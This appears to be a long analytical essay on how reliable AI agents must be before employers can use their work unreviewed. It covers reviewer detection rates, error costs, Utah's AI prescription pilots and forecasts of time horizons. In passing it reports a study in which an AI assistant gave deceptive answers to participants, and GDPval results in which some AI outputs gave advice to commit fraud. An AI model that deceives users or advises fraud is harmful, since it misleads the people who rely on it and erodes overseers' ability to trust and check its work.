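Reviewing a smaller share of results raises the success rate an agent needs. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of faults in the results they look at, an unnoticed fault costs $2,000, and people make errors in 3 percent of the work they redo. Cutting the share reviewed from 89 to 68 percent then raises the required rate for the two-hour task from 78 to 84 percent, even after counting the savings on review. The increase would be smaller if automated review caught some of the same faults.

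He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reverted. Developers were also no more likely to start a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a fault can remain in the code for months without anyone reverting it, and the researchers had no data on defects or service failures.

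AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others from first human review to approval. This is elapsed time, including time in a queue, so it can't serve as the review cost in the formulas.

Reviewers do not seem to have checked code less often just because AI wrote it. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary pull requests and typically 8 percentage points fewer of those written with AI, but the gap disappeared once the study weighted the results by contributor. A few prolific contributors whose work gets little review could produce that pattern. The review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30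 percent for the group the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents at once.

The shortage of reviewers is central to an economic model by Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that computing keeps making work cheaper to automate, while checking it still takes experienced people. Their cost of verifying a task is

$$c_H = w(S) \times \frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

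where S is the reviewer's experience, w(S) is the wage that this experience commands, and t_fb is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right. That takes milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience makes checking faster but also more expensive. A reviewer with twice the experience and three times the wage costs 50 percent more per check.

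Catalini and colleagues predict that companies will use agents without adequate checks where automation is cheap but verification is expensive. They also expect a shortage of future reviewers, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing the tasks that agents are taking over. Their model has no measured values, and it treats the whole wait as a cost, as if the reviewer were paid throughout. For a single employer, it makes more sense to count a long wait as part of the loss from errors, because more work comes to depend on a mistake before anyone finds it.

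### How many errors reviewers catch

Reviewers miss many errors even when finding them is their only job. Raymond Panko had students search a spreadsheet for planted errors in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999). Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups of three found 83 percent. At those detection rates and with a $2,000 error loss, the required success rate is 82 percent with one reviewer and 77 percent with three, even if three reviewers cost three times as much.

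A wrong suggestion from a computer makes errors harder to catch. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans after seeing a category that supposedly came from an AI system. They chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, whatever their experience, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent. A reviewer who catches only 20 percent of faults is hardly worth paying, because the required success rate for the two-hour task would be about 91 percent, the same as with no review.

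Some people don't intend to check. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for reviewing scientific literature, and 22 of 63 participants reported high trust in the system's summaries without further human checking. They had used the system only briefly and were answering a survey question, so their behaviour on real work might differ.

Working times in one study suggest that people check an AI's answers more when checking is easy. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants looked for information in videos, some with a helpful AI assistant and some with one that gave deceptive answers. By the third round, the helpful assistant had cut working time by 15 percent for short videos and 37 percent for long ones. The deceptive assistant saved no time on short videos but saved 24 percent on long ones. The study suggests that some participants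 became suspicious and spent time verifying the answers. The savings may have disappeared on short videos because those are quick to rewatch. A manager who looked only at the time saved on long videos would have thought the deceptive assistant was useful.

#### Why a better agent may get worse review

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in images cluttered with other objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. After a long run of images without a tool, people tend to stop searching sooner.

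If reviewers of AI work behaved the same way, 3.5 unnoticed faults per hundred results would get into use from an agent that failed half the time, and 0.3 from an agent that failed 1 percent of the time. The better agent is still much safer, but unnoticed faults fall by a factor of 12 while the failure rate falls by a factor of 50. An employer who measured the detection rate with the weaker agent and assumed it would stay the same would expect only 0.07 unnoticed faults per hundred results from the better one.

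Over-trust is a separate problem, in which the reviewer believes that errors are rarer than they are. Lijo calculated its cost for a reviewer who otherwise weighs checking time correctly against the cost of errors. If the reviewer thinks the failure rate is m times lower than it is, and finding a fault takes κ minutes on average, the loss per task is

$$\kappa\,(m - 1 - \ln m)$$

provided that the reviewer still does some checking. In the two-hour example, κ is about 12.4 minutes and a minute of review costs $1. Suppose the agent fails 20 percent of the time but the reviewer believes it fails 2 percent of the time. The reviewer then checks for 14 minutes instead of 42, which saves $29. The share of results with an unnoticed fault rises from 0.7 to 6.6 percent, which costs $112 more than catching and redoing them. The net loss is $83 per task. Distrusting the agent by the same factor of ten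 would waste only about $17, so a reviewer who is unsure should assume that the agent is worse than it looks.

Lijo tested over-trust in an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When given the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it that errors were a tenth as common as they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs. The result matters for companies that now rely mostly on automated review, like the one He and colleagues studied, though it is not direct evidence about people. Catalini and colleagues add that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the agent it checks.

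#### Measuring detection at work

An employer can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in the results they receive. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment that employers could copy. Participants judged facts that an AI system had extracted from news articles, 30 percent of which the researchers had made wrong. The researchers timed each judgement, recorded whether it was correct and asked how confident the participant was. They also compared three kinds of help: the original document alone, the three most relevant passages, and an AI-written explanation. An employer could make the same comparison to find out which format makes errors easiest to spot.

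The test needs a fairly large number of planted errors. If a reviewer finds 40 of 50, the true detection rate could be from 66 to 90 percent, and the required success rate for the two-hour task with a $2,000 loss could be from 57 to 80 percent. Planting errors in 30 percent of results probably also makes reviewers more alert than they would be at work, but at a realistic rate of 2 percent, a test would need 2,500 results to include 50 errors. A practical compromise is to plant a few errors every week without announcing when, remove them before anyone uses the results, and count how many the reviewers catch over several months.

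### How often people get the work right

The human standard also needs measuring, since people often make more mistakes than their employers assume. In METR's timed attempts at its longer tasks, people succeeded 51 percent of the time. If an employer used all those results without review and lost $2,000 on each failure, an agent would need a success rate of only about 46 percent to match people on cost. However, METR's workers were new to the systems they worked on, and an employer whose staff failed half the time would probably add checks or abandon the task.

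Error rates for office work depend heavily on what counts as one piece of work. Panko's research on spreadsheets found errors in 1 percent or more of formula cells, even after careful development. In *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, Garza and colleagues pooled studies of how accurately people enter research data. The table converts these rates into the share of whole jobs that would be error-free if errors were independent.

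| Work | Error rate | Size of job | Jobs with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a spreadsheet | 1% of formulas | 100 formulas | 37% |
| Typing data once | 0.29% of fields | 50 fields | 86% |
| Typing data twice and comparing | 0.14% of fields | 50 fields | 93% |
| Extracting data from medical records | 6.57% of fields | 50 fields | 3% |

In practice, errors tend to cluster in difficult jobs, so more jobs are error-free than the table shows. Still, someone who types 99.7 percent of fields correctly may complete only about 86 percent of forms without a mistake. An agent that completes 90 percent of forms without a mistake is better than that person, even though 90 percent sounds much worse than 99.7 percent. To be comparable, the two rates have to use the same unit and the same definition of an error.

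#### Estimating human error without records

Human reliability analysis is a set of methods for estimating how likely people are to make a mistake in a particular task. Engineers developed it for nuclear power and other hazardous industries, where waiting for enough accidents to count them would be unacceptable. One widely used method, HEART (Williams 1986), starts with a base rate b for the type of task. This is 0.04 percent for a completely familiar, well-designed routine, 2 percent for fast and highly practised work that needs little skill, and 16 percent for complex work that needs a lot. The assessor then adjusts for working conditions:

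$$\text{error probability} = b \times \prod_i \bigl[(m_i - 1)\,a_i + 1\bigr]$$

Here mᵢ is the most that condition i can multiply the error rate, and aᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the assessor thinks the condition applies. A shortage of time can multiply the error rate by up to 11. If the assessor sets its strength at 0.4 for fast, practised work, the estimated error rate rises fivefold, from 2 to 10 percent.

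The method can also be used to estimate how often reviewers miss errors. In their 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Swain and Guttmann assume that someone checking routine work misses 10 percent of errors with written instructions and 20 percent without. Two checkers who each miss 20 percent would together miss 4 percent if they worked independently. If the second largely trusts the first, the handbook's formula for high dependence implies that the second misses 60 percent of the errors the first missed, so together they miss 12 percent.

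These rates come partly from expert judgement and mostly concern industrial work, so they are only a first guess for an office task. It is better to measure the rate directly. Lijo recommends auditing finished work done with and without AI, without telling the auditors which is which, and counting as a defect anything the task's owner would send back. The audit should cover work as it leaves the organization, after people have done their usual checks.

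#### "As good as a person" and "almost never wrong"

The usual checks on human work can turn a fairly lenient standard for an agent into a strict one. Suppose the person in the two-hour example is right 97 percent of the time, and a colleague spends 20 minutes reviewing each result and catches 80 percent of the faults. Together they deliver good work 99.4 percent of the time. If nobody reviews the agent's work and each error loses $20,000, an agent that replaces both people needs a success rate of about 98.7 percent, compared with 96 percent to replace a person whose work nobody checked.

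An agent may also have to be more reliable than the people it replaces because its errors can repeat. If 50 employees each misread a tax rule occasionally, their mistakes differ and colleagues may notice the inconsistency. If one agent misreads the rule, it may do so in every file until someone finds out. Each error may also cost more, because the company has to reopen all the files. Human-level reliability is enough when errors are independent and cost the same whoever makes them. Otherwise, an employer may reasonably ask for an agent that is almost never wrong, but the employer should be able to say which extra cost justifies the higher standard.

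### What an error costs

The error loss averages mistakes of very different severity, and a few serious ones can account for most of it. Of GPT-5's losing results in GDPval, experts rated about 3 percent catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. They rated about 26 percent bad but not dangerous and roughly half subpar, and judged the remaining 23 percent better than the professional's version.

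Suppose a subpar result costs an employer $50, a bad one $500 and a catastrophic one $50,000. The average loss is then about $1,650 per losing result, and the catastrophic 3 percent account for nine tenths of it. An employer who examined 100 such results and happened to find one catastrophe instead of three would estimate an average loss of about $650. With six, the estimate would be $3,150. Employers can therefore use past complaints, refunds and repair hours to estimate the cost of ordinary mistakes, but these records are a poor guide to the cost of rare disasters. For those, the employer has to estimate the cost of the worst plausible outcome and test separately how often the agent produces it.

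In many tasks, no mistake could plausibly cause a disaster. Suppose a half-hour internal summary costs $30 in wages or $2 with an agent, and a mistake wastes about $100 of colleagues' time. Without review, the agent needs a success rate of only 69 percent to match the expected cost of using a person who is right 97 percent of the time. Prescribing medicine is different because a mistake can injure someone and the company does not set the standard alone.

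### When a regulator or contract sets the standard

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages with progressively lighter checks.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
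| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The plan lets the company gather evidence while physicians can still stop a bad prescription, then reduces the checks as the evidence grows. The price probably depends on reaching the last stage, since a service that starts at $4.99 a month could hardly afford to have a physician check every case for long.

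One hundred prescriptions are enough to reject a poor system but not to measure a good one precisely. If physicians agreed with the AI 90 percent of the time, it would have about a 6 percent chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100. At a true rate of 98 percent it would almost always pass, but at exactly 95 percent it would fail nearly four times in ten. The test for serious harm is much weaker, because finding no serious harm in 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3 percent, and finding none in 500 is compatible with up to 0.6 percent. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne, which the company chose partly because treatment is low-risk, but not for a drug with potentially fatal effects.

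The third stage depends on the number of cases in the sample. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, physicians would review 100, and a fall in agreement from 95 to 90 percent would raise the expected disagreements from five to ten. With 200 a month, they would review 20, and the same fall would raise the expected disagreements from one to two, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Agreement with physicians is also different from accuracy. Doctronic, another company in Utah, uses AI to renew prescriptions, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The reviewing physicians, who worked for Doctronic, agreed with 91 percent of the renewals that the AI recommended. A second physician examined the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate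 in 97 percent of all cases. Most of the apparent errors were therefore cases on which physicians disagreed. The 97 percent figure is generous, however, because the second physician could overturn an objection but never reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. A fairer test would send the second physician a random sample of both the approved and the questioned renewals.

Utah's agreement with Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, sets a stricter standard. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98 percent. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99 percent. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. A system with a true agreement rate of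 97 percent would pass the first test only about one time in eight. If two physicians would disagree on more than 2 percent of cases, even a perfect system could fail, so anyone writing such a contract should first measure how often the reviewers agree with each other.

Outside standards can also change after a system is in use. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's programme and objected that the state had not consulted it. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

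These agreements relax the licensing rules but leave the companies liable for harm. The acne contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs and requires it to submit its terms of service to the state before launch. Such a liability clause makes the company that decides how much to check pay for the errors it misses, though it doesn't set a success rate.

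An employer that cannot estimate the cost of errors itself can also get a price from a company that takes on the liability. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell insurance on the outcomes of AI work. For the two-hour task with a $2,000 error loss, a person costs $180 including expected mistakes, and the agent's attempt costs $5. Using the agent without review would therefore be cheaper if an insurer covered the full loss for less than $175 per task. The insurer would need its own evidence of how often the agent fails, and would charge more if that evidence were limited.

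## Converting a required success rate into a forecast date

Forecasts based on time horizons usually give the date when the 50 percent horizon will reach some length, such as a working week. An employer who needs a higher success rate has to wait longer for tasks of the same length. If horizons at every success rate double in the same time D, the extra wait is

$$\text{delay} = D \times \log_2\frac{t_{50}}{t_p}$$

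where t_p is the horizon at the required rate p. The logarithm counts how many times the shorter horizon has to double to catch up with the longer one. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 5.5 times its 80 percent horizon, which is about 2.5 doublings. At a doubling time of 7 months, METR's original estimate, agents would reach 80 percent success on tasks of a given length about 17 months after they reached 50 percent. At 3.6 months, a recent estimate, they would need 9 months.

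The table gives the delay for GPT-5, for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a wider gap, and for higher success rates on two of the extrapolated curves.

| Required rate and source of the gap | Doublings | Delay at 7 months | Delay at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent, GPT-5 | 2.5 | 17 months | 9 months |
| 80 percent, Opus 4.6 (corrected) | 3.4 | 24 months | 12 months |
| 99 percent, constant hazard rate | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
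| 99 percent, log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 8.3 | 58 months | 30 months |
| 99.9 percent, constant hazard rate | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |
| 99.9 percent, log-logistic, β = 0.8 | 12.5 | 87 months | 45 months |

Faster progress shortens the delay in months but doesn't change the number of doublings. The choice between the two 99 percent curves moves the date by 15 months at the slower pace and 8 months at the faster one.

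Errors in the horizon estimates also move the forecast date. METR says its error bars have usually been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A factor of two is one doubling, so an error of that size moves the date by 3.6 to 7 months either way. The systematic 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would move the date by 4 to 8 months, but would not change the extra wait for 80 percent success.

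### How fast horizons double

Estimates of the doubling time have become shorter as newer models have been added to the data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave separate figures for 2024 and for 2025 up to August. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) estimated the pace since 2023 in a study of whether companies will build software instead of buying it. The newest figure is associated with the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues.

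| Period | Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | METR | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | ryan_greenblatt | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2023 to October 2026 | Malo and colleagues | 129 days | 7.1 times |
| November 2026 update | Kinniment and colleagues | 3.6 months | 10 times |

The periods overlap and the task suites differ, so the table can't show exactly when progress sped up. METR found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite. It did not re-estimate any pre-2023 models on Time Horizon 1.1, so comparisons with the earliest years have to mix two suites. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite was nearly saturated by February 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), so the most recent growth is the hardest to measure.

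Progress may have sped up further. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a METR assessment of Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's research work probably caused most of the acceleration. If horizons sped up by the same factor, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and the delay from GPT-5's gap would fall to five months. But the estimate is based largely on one company's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is only indirect evidence about horizons.

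Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which they call superexponential growth. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. The 8.3 doublings to 99 percent then take 21 months, instead of 30 at a constant pace. However many doublings are needed, their total time can't exceed ten times the first interval, or 36 months. On this assumption, even a requirement of 99.9 percent or more delays automation by at most three years.

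### Whether horizons at different rates grow at the same pace

The formula assumes the horizon at the required rate doubles as fast as the 50 percent horizon. If it doesn't, D should be the doubling time of the horizon at the required rate, because that horizon has to reach the length of the task.

The assumption looks reasonable at 80 percent. METR describes the 50 and 80 percent trends as very similar and expects true horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, also notes that the chart remains exponential at 80 percent.

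The gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons appeared to widen in 2026, but too little to change the delay much. Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.6 were released 23 months apart. In the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates from before METR corrected its fitting mistake, the 50 percent horizon doubled every 3.0 months between those models, and the 80 percent horizon every 3.3 months. Using the slower figure lengthens a delay by only a tenth, and Barry's adjustment for noise suggests that much of the difference isn't real.

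Horizons at different success rates can also grow at different speeds because they fall in different parts of the task-length scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability moves a horizon across that range. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a measured 99 percent horizon of two minutes. The formula counts 5.9 doublings, or 21 months at the faster pace. But 3.9 of those doublings lie between 2 and 30 minutes. If those 3.9 doublings took no time, the delay would be 7 months. The true delay would be between 7 and 21 months, so the formula overstates it in this case.

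OpenAI's internal success rates suggest that the 80 percent horizon is growing more slowly than the 50 percent horizon. The 50 percent horizon they imply doubled in about five months, while the 80 percent one would take roughly 20. In October, the 50 percent horizon was about eight times the 80 percent one, a gap of three doublings. The 80 percent horizon would therefore reach October's 50 percent level in 15 months if it doubled every five months, but in about five years at its own pace. The 80 percent figures are too uncertain to make five years a credible forecast, but METR's parallel trends come from clean benchmark tasks, and nobody has shown that the trends are also parallel in delegated work.

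### The success rates behind published forecasts

A forecast's date is hard to interpret without its success rate, but people can easily cite one without the other. An example involves *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A commenter under tdo's post compared GPT-5's 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes with a graph based on the scenario, whose superexponential line reached four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter took the shortfall as strong evidence against that growth model.

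At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had published, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon on the same suite was 27 minutes (the 42 minutes in the earlier table comes from Time Horizon 1.1). At 80 percent, the correct rate for this comparison, Opus 4.5 was about 3.2 doublings below the forecast line, which is 11 months behind at the recent pace and 22 months at the older one. Comparing its 50 percent horizon with the line would have made the forecast look slightly too cautious. Naam finds a much larger shortfall on real work. The 80 percent horizons in the original scenario were 111 times those inside OpenAI and 114 times those inside Google, though the rules for counting success also contribute to these ratios.

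The International AI Safety Report 2026 also uses an 80 percent horizon. Converting a date forecast for an 80 percent success rate into one for 99 percent adds 5.8 doublings, assuming a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8. That adds 21 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about three and a half years if it doubles every 7 months.

Malo and colleagues estimated that the time horizon at 50 percent success doubles every 129 days. At that rate, it grows from an 8-hour workday to a 40-hour workweek in about 10 months, and to a 2,000-hour work-year in another two years. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 delays the forecast date by about 10 months, assuming the gap between the two horizons is the same as GPT-5's. An employer who needs 80 percent success on day-long tasks would therefore get it at about the time the 50 percent horizon reaches a week.

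Malo and colleagues call their projections an extrapolation, not a forecast of when customers will switch. Their cost formula covers building, verifying, maintaining and repairing the software, and they leave open whether better agents lower the costs other than building. Market data are mixed so far. In a survey of organizations, 32 percent of respondents said they had skipped at least one software purchase because they could build the functions with coding agents, but purchased software's share of US investment still rose.

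Other forecasts predict when a whole field will be automated, so the formula can't shift their dates directly. A METR researcher published a model of when AI research and development will be almost fully automated, which METR describes as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecasts when AI will be able to replace the best human AI researchers. Its authors all think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Replacing a researcher requires enough reliability for the whole job, including noticing and repairing mistakes, but not a fixed success rate on every task. Replacing an accountant or a pharmacist could require a quite different level of reliability, so a forecast for AI researchers does not give a date for those jobs.

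### Projections by quality

Mertens and colleagues forecast success rates directly, using workers' ratings of AI answers. If progress continues at its past pace, they expect frontier models to reach the following success rates by 2030. Each range covers tasks of different lengths.

| Quality of the answer | Projected success rate by 2030 |
|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient | 88 to 97 percent |
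| At least as good as an average worker's | 85 to 96 percent |
| Better than an average worker's | 78 to 91 percent |

These projections seem slow given how fast horizons grew in the same data. The length of tasks that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than any in the table above, but the failure rate halved only every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

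Both can be true because success in this study hardly depends on task length. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 2^β, where β is the slope of the success curve. If the horizon doubles every D months, the odds double every D/β months, so a short doubling time brings high success rates quickly only if the curve is steep. With a slope of 0.12 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, the odds take almost two years to double. With GPT-5's slope of 0.81 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they take about four and a half months.

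Requiring a higher success rate would move the forecast date back by several years. Frontier models failed on about 30 percent of 1.5-hour tasks in the third quarter of 2025. If the failure rate keeps halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years, it will fall to 5 percent in 2031 or 2032 and to 1 percent between 2036 and 2039. Rating errors could delay the measured date further, because no model can score 99 percent if raters wrongly reject even 2 percent of good answers.

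Mertens and colleagues call their projections an upper bound because limits on computing power or slower innovation could hold progress back. But their data end in 2025, and if METR is right that AI has since accelerated AI research, progress could be faster than they project. Their projected dates apply to written answers, not to agents working in a company's systems.

### How earlier forecasts have done

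Forecasts of time horizons have been both too long and too short. ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling, and suggested that such progress might have meant a 50 percent horizon of 8 hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. He concluded that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate.

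Cotra erred in the other direction. On January 14, 2026, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the 50 percent horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her median because growth might have sped up. In early March, after METR had measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

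Opus 4.6 was still below her 20th-percentile forecast for the end of December, but she changed her mind because ten months remained. From 12 hours in early February, the time horizon would grow to about 35 hours by the end of December if it doubled every 7 months, and to just under 100 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Her January median would have required growth to slow to a doubling every 11 months.

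Faisal estimates GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at a working week, or about 40 hours. That estimate is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well below her March guess, but it does not cover the models released in November. Time Horizon 1.1 cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the forecasts cannot be judged precisely. The January median was probably too low, but the evidence doesn't yet show that the March guess was right.

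Cotra also reported that, of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than 8 hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only 4 reliably. A forecaster would therefore conclude that the model can do about three quarters of these tasks if any success counts, but only about a fifth if it must succeed reliably.

### How much the required rate matters in the long run

One view is that the required success rate matters little because exponential growth soon closes any gap. This is fairly convincing for requirements of up to about 90 percent. At the recent pace, growth would close the gap between GPT-5's 50 and 80 percent time horizons in 9 months. Companies can take that long to approve and install a new system, and errors in the measured horizon can move the date by almost as much. Going from 50 to 90 percent takes four doublings on the log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8,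 or 14 months at the recent pace.

The failures that remain when an agent succeeds on 99 percent or more of its tasks may have different causes from the failures eliminated earlier. Suppose an agent fails on 10 percent of a company's tasks: 8 percent because of technical mistakes and 2 percent because it misunderstands what the user wanted. The rate of technical failures halves every 5 months, and the rate of misunderstandings halves every 30 months. The next table compares this agent with one whose failures all halve every 5 months.

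| Required success rate | All failures halve every 5 months | Two points halve every 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 5 months | 6 months |
| 99 percent | 17 months | about 34 months |

The slow failures delay 95 percent success by about a month but double the time needed to reach 99 percent. They would also be very hard to detect from the agent's current success rate, since they cause only a fifth of its failures.

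Some evidence suggests that such failures exist. Because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work that no program can score, judgement may improve more slowly than coding. Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. But doing worse on judgement tasks at one point in time doesn't prove slower improvement, and METR's 80 percent horizons have roughly kept pace with its 50 percent ones. Nobody has tracked a 99 percent horizon for long enough to settle the question.

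Cotra suggests that longer work is easier to divide, so that most software projects lasting many months are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks. If this held completely, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that it holds completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

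Dividing a project into shorter tasks also replaces the need for a long horizon with the need for a high success rate. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 25 tasks of 80 hours, all of which have to succeed, and nobody checks them until the end. For the project to succeed 80 percent of the time, each task has to succeed 99.1 percent of the time. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent that succeeds at 80 percent of 80-hour tasks needs its horizon to double 4.6 more times to reach that rate, the same number of doublings it needs to do the whole project at 80 percent. On a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8, reaching 99.1 percent takes 6.0 doublings, so dividing the project would delay the date when the agent could complete it. Dividing the project saves time only if someone can check the parts and have the faulty ones redone.

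### A worked forecast

Suppose a financial analyst spends two hours a month on each department's budget report, and the employer wants to know when an agent could take over the reports. The costs are the same as in the earlier two-hour example, with a $2,000 loss from a faulty report, an analyst who is right 97 percent of the time, and no review. The agent then has to succeed at least 91.25 percent of the time.

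The employer tests a current agent on 100 past reports in December 2026, and 57 of the results are good enough to use. This matches the agent from earlier sections, whose 50 percent horizon on the employer's own tasks was 2 hours 53 minutes. Because the test used reports of the right length, the employer can work with success rates instead of horizons. If s is the current success rate and p the required one, the wait is

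$$T = \frac{D}{\beta} \times \log_2\frac{p/(1-p)}{s/(1-s)}$$

The required odds of success are 10.4 to 1 and the current odds are 1.33 to 1, so the odds have to double almost three times. With a slope of 0.8, that takes 3.7 doublings of the horizon. A doubling time of 5 months, roughly midway between the recent and the older estimates, puts the date just under 19 months away, in June 2028.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

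| Assumption | Changed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | | June 2028 |
| Required success rate | 72 percent (review catches 80 percent of faults) | June 2027 |
| | 96 percent (no review, $20,000 loss) | March 2029 |
| | 99 percent (set by a contract) | March 2030 |
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | January 2028 |
| | 7 months | February 2029 |
| Slope | 1.0 | March 2028 |
| | 0.6 | December 2028 |
| Current success rate | 67 percent (top of the test's 95 percent interval) | February 2028 |
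| | 47 percent (bottom of the interval) | October 2028 |
| Share of reports the agent can never do | 5 percent | January 2029 |
| | 10 percent | Never |

Within these ranges, the required success rate affects the forecast date most. Adding a 20-minute review brings the date forward by a year, and a contract that demands 99 percent success delays it by almost two years. If a reviewer caught every fault, the required rate would be 21 percent and the employer could start using the agent now. The employer controls the review but not the pace of AI progress, so it makes sense to decide on the review first.

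The share of reports that the agent can never do could matter even more. If one report in ten depends on a conversation that nobody wrote down, no improvement in the agent's ability will raise its success rate above 90 percent. To exceed that limit, the employer would have to record the missing information, or identify those reports beforehand and leave them to the analyst.

Using the benchmark horizon would have made the forecast too early. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and the same slope should succeed on 78 percent of two-hour tasks, which would move the forecast from June 2028 to September 2027. If the reports were more like the writing tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied, with a slope of 0.12 and a doubling time of 2.7 months, the forecast date would be in 2032.

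If the agent can eventually do nearly all the reports, a reasonable forecast for unreviewed reports with a $2,000 loss is mid-2028, with a range from August 2027 to May 2030. Because several assumptions could be wrong at once, the early date combines the favourable values for the doubling time, slope and current success rate, and the late date combines the unfavourable ones.

The employer can narrow the range by repeating the test with newer agents. In the central forecast, the odds of success double about every six months, so an agent tested in June 2027 should succeed on about 72 reports in 100. But if the two tests used separate sets of 100 reports, scores of 57 and 72 would be compatible with a doubling time anywhere from 3 months to 5 years. With 500 reports in each test, the same success rates would narrow the doubling time to between 4 and 11 months.
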